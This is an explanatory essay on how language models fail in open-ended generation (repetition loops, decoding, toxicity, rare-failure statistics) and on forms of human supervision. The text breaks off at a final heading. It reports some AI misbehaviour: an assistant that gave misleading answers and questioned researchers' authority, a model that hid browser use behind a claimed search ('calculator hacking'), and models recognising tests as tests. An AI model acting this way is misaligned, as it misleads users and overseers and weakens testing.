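# Failures of open-ended text generation and the case for human supervision

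## How language models write text, and what it means to supervise them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, writing aids and customer-service systems run on such models. Most of what they write is fluent and to the point. Some of it is abusive, incoherent or dangerously wrong, and the companies that build the models cannot tell beforehand which replies will be. A common proposal is therefore to keep a person in charge of what the model sends. How much that helps depends on how the failures arise and how often.

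### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the opening "So long and thanks for". In its simplified version, with only four candidate words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. If the program then picks "the", the model will probably favour "fish" next if its training text contained Douglas Adams's phrase "So long, and thanks for all the fish" often enough. Generation stops when the program picks a special token that marks the end.

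The program never revises a token it has picked. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if the program picks an odd word early, the model continues from it just as it would from a word the user had typed.

Decoding is the step that turns probabilities into a chosen token. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It gives the same output every time for the same input, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that output as generic and often repetitive. At worst, it repeats the same passage over and over. Random sampling instead draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which can make the output too unpredictable. Each unlikely token has a tiny probability, but the vocabulary holds so many of them that the program regularly draws one. If these tokens held just 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token reply would avoid them all only about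 13% of the time.

Developers usually choose a point between these methods using a setting called temperature. The model's raw output is a score for each token, and in the textbook example the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The program first divides every score by the temperature. To turn the scores into probabilities, it then raises the constant e to the power of each one and divides each result by their total. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them, as the textbook's figures show.

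| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The zeros in the top row come from rounding. A power of e is never exactly zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of being chosen. Some decoding methods cut off the unlikely tokens, which reduces nonsense but does much less to prevent harmful text, since a cruel or dangerous sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words.

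### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because either can follow a question on a web page.

Developers use two further rounds of training to make a language model behave like an assistant. In one, they train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. In the other, they use pairs of replies that people have marked as better and worse. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the use of paired replies with the question "How can I embezzle money?" One reply declines and points out that embezzling is a felony, while the other begins with fake expense reports. Training makes replies like the one that declines more probable and replies like the other less probable. A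 model trained in these two ways is called an instruction-tuned model, and nearly every chatbot the public uses is one.

Making a harmful reply less likely does not rule it out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round their safety training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced a harmful reply at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the replies, and its mistakes could add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would, through those errors alone, flag 63% of requests at least once. The low result for Olmo suggests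 that this judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on that model's replies. Some of the 74% may therefore be due to judging errors, but it seems unlikely that all of it is.

### Open-ended generation and its failure modes

In open-ended generation, many different continuations would be acceptable, as in conversation or stories, whereas other requests have one right answer. Open-ended requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorted a collection of real questions that people had put to GPT-4 and found 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 closed ones. This ratio of three to one is rough, because the study kept only short, inoffensive questions in English and used another model to sort them. Of the open-ended questions, 58% asked for creative writing of some kind and 23.6% for an explanation of a concept (a question could carry several labels).

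Open-ended text generation is also hard to test because there is no answer key. A tester can check a sum against the correct total, but a person or program has to judge each bedtime story, or each reply to someone who has had a bad day, on its merits.

Such text has several recognisable failure modes. It can become incoherent, with sentences that contradict one another or stop making sense. It can drift off the subject even when each sentence is passable by itself. It can also be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or hateful. Researchers usually measure toxicity with an automatic classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1.

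Conversation involves a second party, so it can fail in ways that a story or an essay cannot. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) sort the dangers of chatbots into three kinds in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*.

The instigator effect occurs when the system itself produces harmful content. It is also called the Tay effect, after a Microsoft chatbot that posted hateful messages in 2016. What counts as harmful can depend on the audience. For example, one chatbot read out a news article with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which matters only if a child is listening.

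The yea-sayer effect occurs when a language model agrees with harmful content from a user. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that turned users' own phrases back on them. An otherwise harmless reply such as "I agree with you!" becomes harmful when it follows a hateful remark.

In the impostor effect, the system gives unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. Dinan and colleagues cite an example from an earlier study of voice assistants. A participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, named after the back pain, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until ten. The researchers in that study rated the potential harm as death, although Siri's reply contained no advice.

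The three kinds differ in what an observer needs to notice them. An observer can often recognise an instigator from the reply alone. Recognising a yea-sayer also requires the message before it, and recognising an impostor requires some knowledge of the person's circumstances and often of medicine. Dinan and colleagues make a similar distinction between remedies. Cleaner training data and better modelling may stop a system from producing abuse, but dealing with agreement and bad advice requires a system that recognises a dangerous situation and acts accordingly, for example by consulting a human expert. They wrote about the chatbots of 2021, which were far weaker than today's, but the categories don't depend on that weakness.

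### Predictable averages, unpredictable replies

Developers know a good deal about a model before they release it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried to separate what developers know from what they don't. They started with scaling laws. If a developer increases computing power, training data and model size together in the right proportions, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough for a company to estimate this error before it pays for the training, and performance across many tasks tends to improve as the error falls.

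An average over a vast range of text can change smoothly even when a small part of it changes abruptly. The paper compares this to weather, where a season is easier to forecast than a day. One of its examples is three-digit addition in versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. If useful abilities can appear this suddenly, so can harmful ones, and tests on a smaller model would not reveal them.

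Users add further uncertainty because they can type anything. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. Testing a product for its intended use therefore doesn't cover everything users may do with it.

A language model's output can be surprising even when the input is fixed. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant with 52 billion parameters to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems instead of giving the insult or refusal one would expect. It also got facts wrong, giving the wrong year and the wrong error for IBM's Watson and the wrong error for Tay. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority to ask. One conversation can't show how often such failures happen, but this one shows that a reply can fail in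 a way nobody would have thought to check for.

The same authors found that the average toxicity of generated text rose smoothly with model size. Average rates of bad behaviour can therefore be predictable too, and recent work has made such predictions much more useful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, deleted the old model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on the same categories.

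For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. In the worst miss, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only a rate and would not identify which users receive the bad replies.

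### The arithmetic of rare failures

What, then, may a developer conclude from a test without any failures? Suppose the developer runs n independent tests and all are clean. If each reply has a probability p of failing, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely the clean run becomes, and statisticians by convention stop taking p seriously once that chance falls below 5%. The boundary lies where

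(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

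Ten thousand tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. A chatbot can send a million replies in a short time, and at that rate about 300 of them would fail. There may be no failures, but the tests cannot rule out 300. To lower the limit to one failure per million replies, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

People query language models billions of times a day, according to Angell and colleagues. If one reply in a million is harmful, a service that answers a million queries a day will produce an average of one harmful reply a day, and one that answers a billion will produce a thousand.

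The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof of safety and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles, and 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 600 failures in a million replies.

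The derivation also makes a larger assumption, that the tests resemble real use. It treats each test as an independent draw from the same stream of requests that users will send, answered under the same settings. Ten thousand rewordings of fifty questions don't meet that condition, and neither do tests that the model can recognise as tests, since it may behave differently in them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional test material as a test almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for replayed conversations.

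Replaying real conversations is therefore a decent answer to the problem of resemblance, though users may change their habits when a new model arrives. It leaves the problem of numbers where it was. OpenAI puts the floor of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages, and adds that a failure which occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of a million. (The chance that it does is a little under 10%.)

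Developers can instead build the test from prompts likely to cause failures. They do this routinely, under the name red teaming, and it finds failures that random sampling would miss. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a search shows where and how a model fails, not how probable the failure is in any given population of prompts.

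Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail and ignores how likely a passing query was to fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimate, for every test query, the probability that the model's output will show the unwanted behaviour. They do this either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may have a one in a thousand or a one in a billion chance of producing one, and the difference matters a great deal when the model is used at scale.

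They then rank the queries and look at the most dangerous ones. Once rescaled by taking logarithms twice, the highest values fall roughly along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the top ten values and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be among ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many. In one set of trials, the queries asked for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

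A factor of ten is coarse, but a pass-or-fail test of 900 queries with no failures could only have shown that the failure rate was between zero and one in 300. The experiments also showed that at least one harmful output can be likely even when no single query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

The method still has fairly severe limits. It only works for behaviour that someone has already thought to look for, so it would have missed the assistant's odd list of other systems' offences. The whole forecast is based on ten data points. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the expectation that the line continues to billions of queries is an untested extrapolation. The method, too, assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which is false when hostile users adapt their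 requests to what works. Forecasting gives a developer a better idea of how many failures to expect, but it does not catch any of them.

### Three forms of human supervision

Human supervision is any arrangement in which a person can stop, change or correct what a model sends to others, so an automatic filter alone does not qualify. These arrangements differ mainly in when the person acts.

Under prior approval, a person must approve each output before anyone receives it. This is the only form of supervision that can stop a harmful message before it reaches anyone, but it works only as well as the reviewer's judgement. Most people would stop a slur. A reviewer would have to look up the invented story about Watson to stop it, and would need to know something about drugs to stop a bad answer about opioids and alcohol. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence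 contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. If a million replies contain 300 failures and the reviewer catches 90% of them, 30 still go out.

Prior approval is also slow and expensive. At 30 seconds per reply, a million replies would take one person about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Every user also has to wait for someone to read the reply, which is tolerable for a letter but hardly workable in a chat.

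In live monitoring, a person watches a conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. This suits harm that builds up over many messages, such as a chatbot agreeing a little more each time with a user's worst ideas, because the watcher sees the whole exchange. The watcher cannot retract a message the user has already read. In the Siri example, a watcher might have stepped in because the participant repeated the misunderstanding aloud. If the participant had simply seen the alarm appear and put the phone away, the watcher would have had nothing to interrupt.

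Nobody can watch thousands of conversations at once, so on a large service software would have to select which ones a person sees, and that person can't judge the ones it misses. Dinan and colleagues advise bringing in a human expert, but this has the same problem. It relies on the system to detect a dangerous situation, and the impostor effect occurs when the system fails to do so.

In after-the-fact review, a person reads all or a sample of the outputs once they have been released. The reviewer corrects harm where that is still possible by deleting a public post, contacting the user, or having the developer change the model. This is the cheapest form of supervision and does not delay outputs. It does not protect the first person to receive a harmful message, though it may protect later recipients.

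How much a reviewer finds depends on how much they read, and the rule of three applies here too. If someone reads a random 1% of the million replies in the earlier example, which included 300 failures, the sample of 10,000 will contain about three failures on average and has a one in twenty chance of containing none. Reading a sample is in effect another test, but on real traffic, so there is no concern about whether the test inputs resemble real use. Within a day, the reviewer will find abuse that occurs in one of every hundred replies. But a failure that occurs once in a million replies will almost certainly reach a user before a reviewer sees it, and the developer will probably hear of it from that user.

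## Repetition, incoherence and drifting off the subject

A text can repeat itself, stop making sense or drift off its subject even when nothing in it is abusive or dangerous. Researchers understand these failures better than most others because much of the problem starts in the decoding step, where they can change one setting and observe the effect.

### Why the most probable text repeats

In the classic study, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. They gave it the openings of web documents and had it write continuations of up to 200 tokens with different decoding methods. They then counted the texts that ended in a loop, meaning that a phrase of two or more tokens occurred at least three times at the end. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts did, compared with 0.28% of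 human-written texts.

Greedy decoding picks the best token at each step, which may lead to a worse sentence later, but loops also occur with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. With 16 candidates, 28.94% of the texts ended in a loop. The researchers found that wider searches looped less, largely because they produced shorter texts. When they asked for the rest of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, a search with 32 candidates repeated the name of one Mexican university over and over.

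The problem is therefore the goal of finding the most probable text, because human writing is not the most probable writing. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so a writer who always used the most predictable word would tell readers very little.

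Repetition also reinforces itself, because each time a phrase recurs, GPT-2 gives it a higher probability of recurring again. The researchers found this with the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones. Greedy decoding has no randomness that could break the cycle.

### The unreliable tail and nucleus sampling

Sampling from the full distribution almost never loops (0.22% of texts), but it produces text that is too unpredictable, with a perplexity of 22.73, well above that of human writing. The cause is the many unlikely tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, that together receive more probability than they should. In a story about whales stranded in Western Australia, this method introduced the migration of the "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.

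Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p. The developer sets a threshold p, such as 0.9. At each step the program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only the smallest group from the top of the list whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then divides each of those probabilities by the group's total, so that they add up to 1, and draws a token from the group.

Suppose the text so far is "The whale was lying on the". The model gives "beach" a probability of 0.50, "shore" 0.25, "sand" 0.12 and "rocks" 0.08, and 10,000 other tokens share the last 0.05. The top three probabilities add up to 0.87, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so "rocks" is also included, bringing the total to 0.95. Each method then picks the next token using these probabilities.

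| Next token | Greedy | Plain sampling | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| shore | 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| sand | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| rocks | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| all 10,000 others | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling never draws from the tail here and still varies its wording.

An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens at every step, which is too few when hundreds of words would fit and too many when only one does. The nucleus changes size with the distribution, so if "beach" had a probability of 0.93, it would be the only word kept.

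With p at 0.95, nucleus sampling gave a perplexity of 13.13 and a loop rate of 0.36%, both close to human writing. It also scored highest on a measure combining human ratings and statistics. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why cut-offs work. They proved that discarding all tokens below some probability can guarantee that every token the program draws has a true probability above zero, meaning it could really occur at that point in the text.

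The guarantee covers only single tokens, so a text made of possible tokens can still drift off its subject. The nucleus continuation of the whale story moved from whales to birds and stayed there. Software would detect the greedy loops first, since it only has to count repetitions. It could also flag much of the plain sampling, because that text is measurably less probable than human writing. The whale story would pass both checks, and a reader would be the first to notice the change of subject. A developer can use a second language model to check whether a text keeps to its subject, but that model makes mistakes too.

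### Loops return in reasoning models

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would stop repeating themselves as long as training consisted of predicting one word at a time. Repetition did become less common for a while, as models grew and developers used better instruction data. It returned with reasoning models, which work through problems at length in writing before they answer.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested openly available reasoning models on problems from an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each temperature and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Under this strict definition, a response that restated a fact five times would not count as looping.

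All the reasoning models looped at low temperature. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), a distilled version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Distilled models are trained to imitate the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small distilled model, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate was 51% on the hardest third of the problems and 13% on the easiest third.

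The most telling result is that the student loops more often than its teacher. A student that had learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often, so the extra loops must come from imperfect learning. Pipis and colleagues give a small mathematical model of how this could happen.

At some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The correct step differs from problem to problem. There are n possibilities, all equally common, and the student cannot work out which one a given problem calls for. Training rewards it for matching the teacher's text, and the best it can do is to learn how often each step occurs overall. The easy step occurs with probability p everywhere. Each useful step is right in only one problem out of n, so the student gives it a probability of

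(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives each useful step a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The teacher gives the correct step 0.7 and the easy step 0.3, so greedy decoding from the teacher would make progress. The student's most probable step is the easy one, at 0.3, so greedy decoding from the student restates the fact. This returns the student to where it started, and it restates the fact again. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this loop, because each gets about 0.23 (0.7/3), but two are not, because each gets 0.35.

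With the same numbers, raising the temperature to 1 makes the program take one of the five useful steps 70% of the time, which breaks the loop. But it takes the correct one only 14% of the time, so the student usually moves on in the wrong direction.

Pipis and colleagues checked the idea by training a small model to find its way through a kind of maze in which five corridors lead off a junction. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model failed to learn which corridor was right. Under greedy decoding it often shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal 5.48% of the time, when choosing a corridor at random would have worked 20% of the time. With shorter corridors, which made the choice easier to learn, the loops vanished. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored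 wrong corridors, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. (These figures come from a rerun after a reader pointed out a fault in the maze experiments. It did not affect the tests of existing models.)

A maze is very different from a mathematics problem, but one of the real transcripts fits the account. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating how to sort a pair of letters. When the researchers gave the teacher model that text, cut off just before the loop, it made progress, even under greedy decoding.

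Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, disagree about which models loop, as they found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. They wrote 700 tasks designed to cause trouble, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits and solving recursive puzzles. The worst model looped on 62% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, looped on 4.7% with reasoning switched on.

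Their separate counts of repeated digits and repeated statements are consistent with both views. In the Qwen3 family, repeated statements fell from 10.4% of responses at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, while repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Repeated statements were also less common in the larger distilled Qwen models. Long calculations naturally produce runs of identical digits, and base models get stuck repeating digits too, so imperfect learning may mainly explain repeated statements. One distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped on only 15% of the tasks, so distillation does not always lead to frequent looping.

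### Why a loop is hard to leave

Nucleus sampling, proposed in 2019 as a remedy for repetitive text, can make a loop permanent. It draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, so when a single token's probability reaches p, no other token can be drawn. In a loop, the probability of repeating rises with each repetition. With p = 0.9, once that probability passes 0.9 at every position in the repeated passage, the program can only continue the loop.

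Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated passages up to 200 times and calculated whether any other continuation was still possible. At p = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked, depending on the model, while none were under plain sampling. Plain sampling may still not end a loop before the length limit, because the continuations that would end it can have tiny probabilities. With all cut-offs removed and the temperature at 0.6, one model still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 texts, compared with 59 at its usual settings.

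The usual countermeasure is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Suppose a loop token has a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Subtracting 1 from its score divides the odds by e (about 2.72), leaving 36 to 1, or 97%. That is still above 90%, so the loop stays locked. Subtracting 3 lowers the probability to 83%, which gives the model a real chance of leaving the loop. But in these models the typical odds after 200 repetitions were at least 400 to 1, and a penalty of 3 would still leave the probability at about 95% or higher. A fixed penalty therefore only delays the point at which the loop locks. A penalty that keeps growing with each repetition eventually breaks the loop, provided that unused tokens retain some probability.

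Strong repetition penalties damage good text, because it also repeats words. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty on one of Google's Gemma 4 models that divides the positive scores of words already used by 1.3. In 22 of 30 attempts to write a program in Rust, the output ran to the length limit and its syntax steadily worsened. The model had already used the command "writeln!", so the penalty pushed it towards "writable!", which does not exist. Refusals changed from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 left the code intact.

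DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, can also suppress repetition that a text needs. Chen and Wang found that it lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. When users asked for something to be repeated word for word, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so a loop made of short lines never builds up a large penalty. Chen and Wang's alternative bases the penalty on how often a continuation has recurred instead of the length of the match. It kept the models' usual accuracy in mathematics, and only one text in 1,800 looped until it reached the length limit, but it restored only about half of the copying ability lost with DRY.

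Repetition penalties can replace an obvious failure with one that a supervisor is less likely to notice. A program that counts repetitions will catch a loop but miss an error such as "writable!". A compiler would reject that word, but someone has to check the working to find a wrong answer in algebra.

### Repairs inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the causes of repetition inside the network. A language model uses a process called attention to weight each earlier token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that during a loop, part of this process becomes fixed on the most recent text. The model also stores a record of earlier tokens to save computation, and repeated text that builds up there reinforces the loop. The researchers' program, also called LoopGuard, deletes the repeated text from the record. It reduced the frequency of loops by more than 90 percentage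 points on prompts designed to cause them.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the internal activity of Qwen models into features and found some that rose sharply when endless repetition began. Strengthening these features made normal responses repeat, and weakening them reduced repetition, which is good evidence that they help to cause it. However, the same features were active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, so training the model to suppress them could also have damaged its ability to do so.

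Ordinary training seldom reduces repetition much, because loops are too rare for the model to learn from. The team therefore used the features to produce looping answers deliberately and added them to training as examples to avoid. In three models, repetition fell much faster and further with these examples. The effect on other abilities was mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, scores rose by 2.3 points in multilingual mathematics and fell by 2.1 in following instructions.

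Lazaridis and colleagues directly edited the weights of Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck in loops when writing long factual lists. When they asked the smallest model for all 88 constellations, one answer gave 47 mostly correct entries and then repeated "Volans" 41 times. Reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 test texts they had used to choose the edit. On 96 new texts, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4.

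Across four models, the best edits to each cut the total number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new texts. All of those loops occurred on reworded versions of the original prompts, so the result may not hold for other tasks. For one of the four models, editing randomly chosen comparable parts worked about as well.

Some of the remaining failures no longer looked like loops. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models could produce thousands of tokens of corrections about one episode title, with repeated statements that they must be hallucinating and new attempts in slightly different words. Suppressing repetition doesn't give a model a fact it lacks. The loop detector missed much of this because it checked for exact repeats or identical lines. A reader would see the problem within a page, but many products hide the reasoning, so the user may notice only a long wait.

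Software can sometimes detect a loop before it starts. LoopGuard checks for falling variety in the wording, text that compresses unusually well and long runs of near-certain predictions. Duan and colleagues found that models often repeat the same ideas before they repeat themselves word for word. Their monitor uses the model's internal state and predicted between 64% and 76% of statement loops, on average about 36 to 51 sentences before they began.

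It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses, so a larger share of its alarms were correct than would be if looping were rare. If 50 responses in 1,000 loop, a monitor that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the rest will raise about 38 correct alarms and 285 false ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the program try again, but it would soon exhaust a person who had to check each one.

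### Is the data or the network to blame?

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) sets out a dispute over why models repeat themselves. One explanation is that their training text is repetitive. The other is that mechanisms in the trained network cause repetition, especially those that copy earlier text. The best evidence for the first explanation comes from a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive data produced more repetitive output. They also reduced repetition by making the model ignore some repeated words during training.

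Vera Zúñiga tested whether 17 existing models end up repeating a single token for ever. Each run starts from two random tokens and keeps adding the most probable next token, given only the last two. Pythia-160M got stuck on one token from 43% of the starting points and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text, so size and training data alone don't determine how often this happens.

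The comparison is weaker evidence than Li's experiment, because the models also differ in their training schedules and many other choices. Vera Zúñiga says the comparison cannot refute a study that changed the data and measured the result. The test is also very unlike normal use, and nine tokens of preceding text can change a model's result completely.

The two accounts seem to me to be mostly compatible, since data can teach a habit that the network's copying machinery then carries out.

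In their maze experiments, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. The model behaved normally at first, but once it started to loop, its probability of continuing climbed towards 1. Cleaner training data might prevent this looping, but a model that already loops needs one of the repairs to decoding or weights.

### Faults in the serving software

A bug in the software that runs a model can cause the same symptoms, even when the model itself is sound. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with nonsense. In its incident report, OpenAI blamed an update that had introduced a bug into the step that chooses tokens. Computers represent each token as a number, and the program was choosing slightly wrong numbers, so the words made no sense together. The cause was low-level routines that gave incorrect results on certain configurations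 of graphics chips. OpenAI first announced that it was investigating reports of unexpected responses, which suggests that users noticed the problem before its software detected it.

Anthropic had a longer episode in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. It described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes corrupted the step that selects the most probable tokens.

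Users complained for weeks before Anthropic understood what was happening. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

A simple program can spot Thai characters in an English answer, and Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters. A person approving each reply would also have stopped those answers. The misrouted requests were harder to catch because a reply that is somewhat worse than usual looks much like an ordinary mediocre one. Regular users could notice the change by comparing replies with those from the month before, but they could not tell a server fault from bad luck.

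## Toxic continuations of harmless prompts

A language model can produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens by giving five models the beginnings of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the prompts and measures, and much of the work on preventing toxic text has aimed to lower models' scores on them.

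### How the test works

Gehman and colleagues drew their sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with the Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had trained on reader comments, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. When scored on their own, 21,744 of the prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not.

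The non-toxic prompts are harmless to read, but they are not a fair sample of what people type. About 50,000 of the whole sentences were toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts were, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. Some contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of", and prompts like these were among those that led every model to write something toxic.

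For each prompt, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and scored them with Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
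|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 version in this test but did about the same, with a toxicity probability of 50% for harmless prompts and 87% for toxic ones. Ganguli and colleagues later found that average toxicity rose with model size. The most likely source of the problem is the training text. Perspective rated 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, and at least 40,000 of the documents had also appeared on a forum that Reddit restricted access to.

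### Why the worst of 25 looks so different

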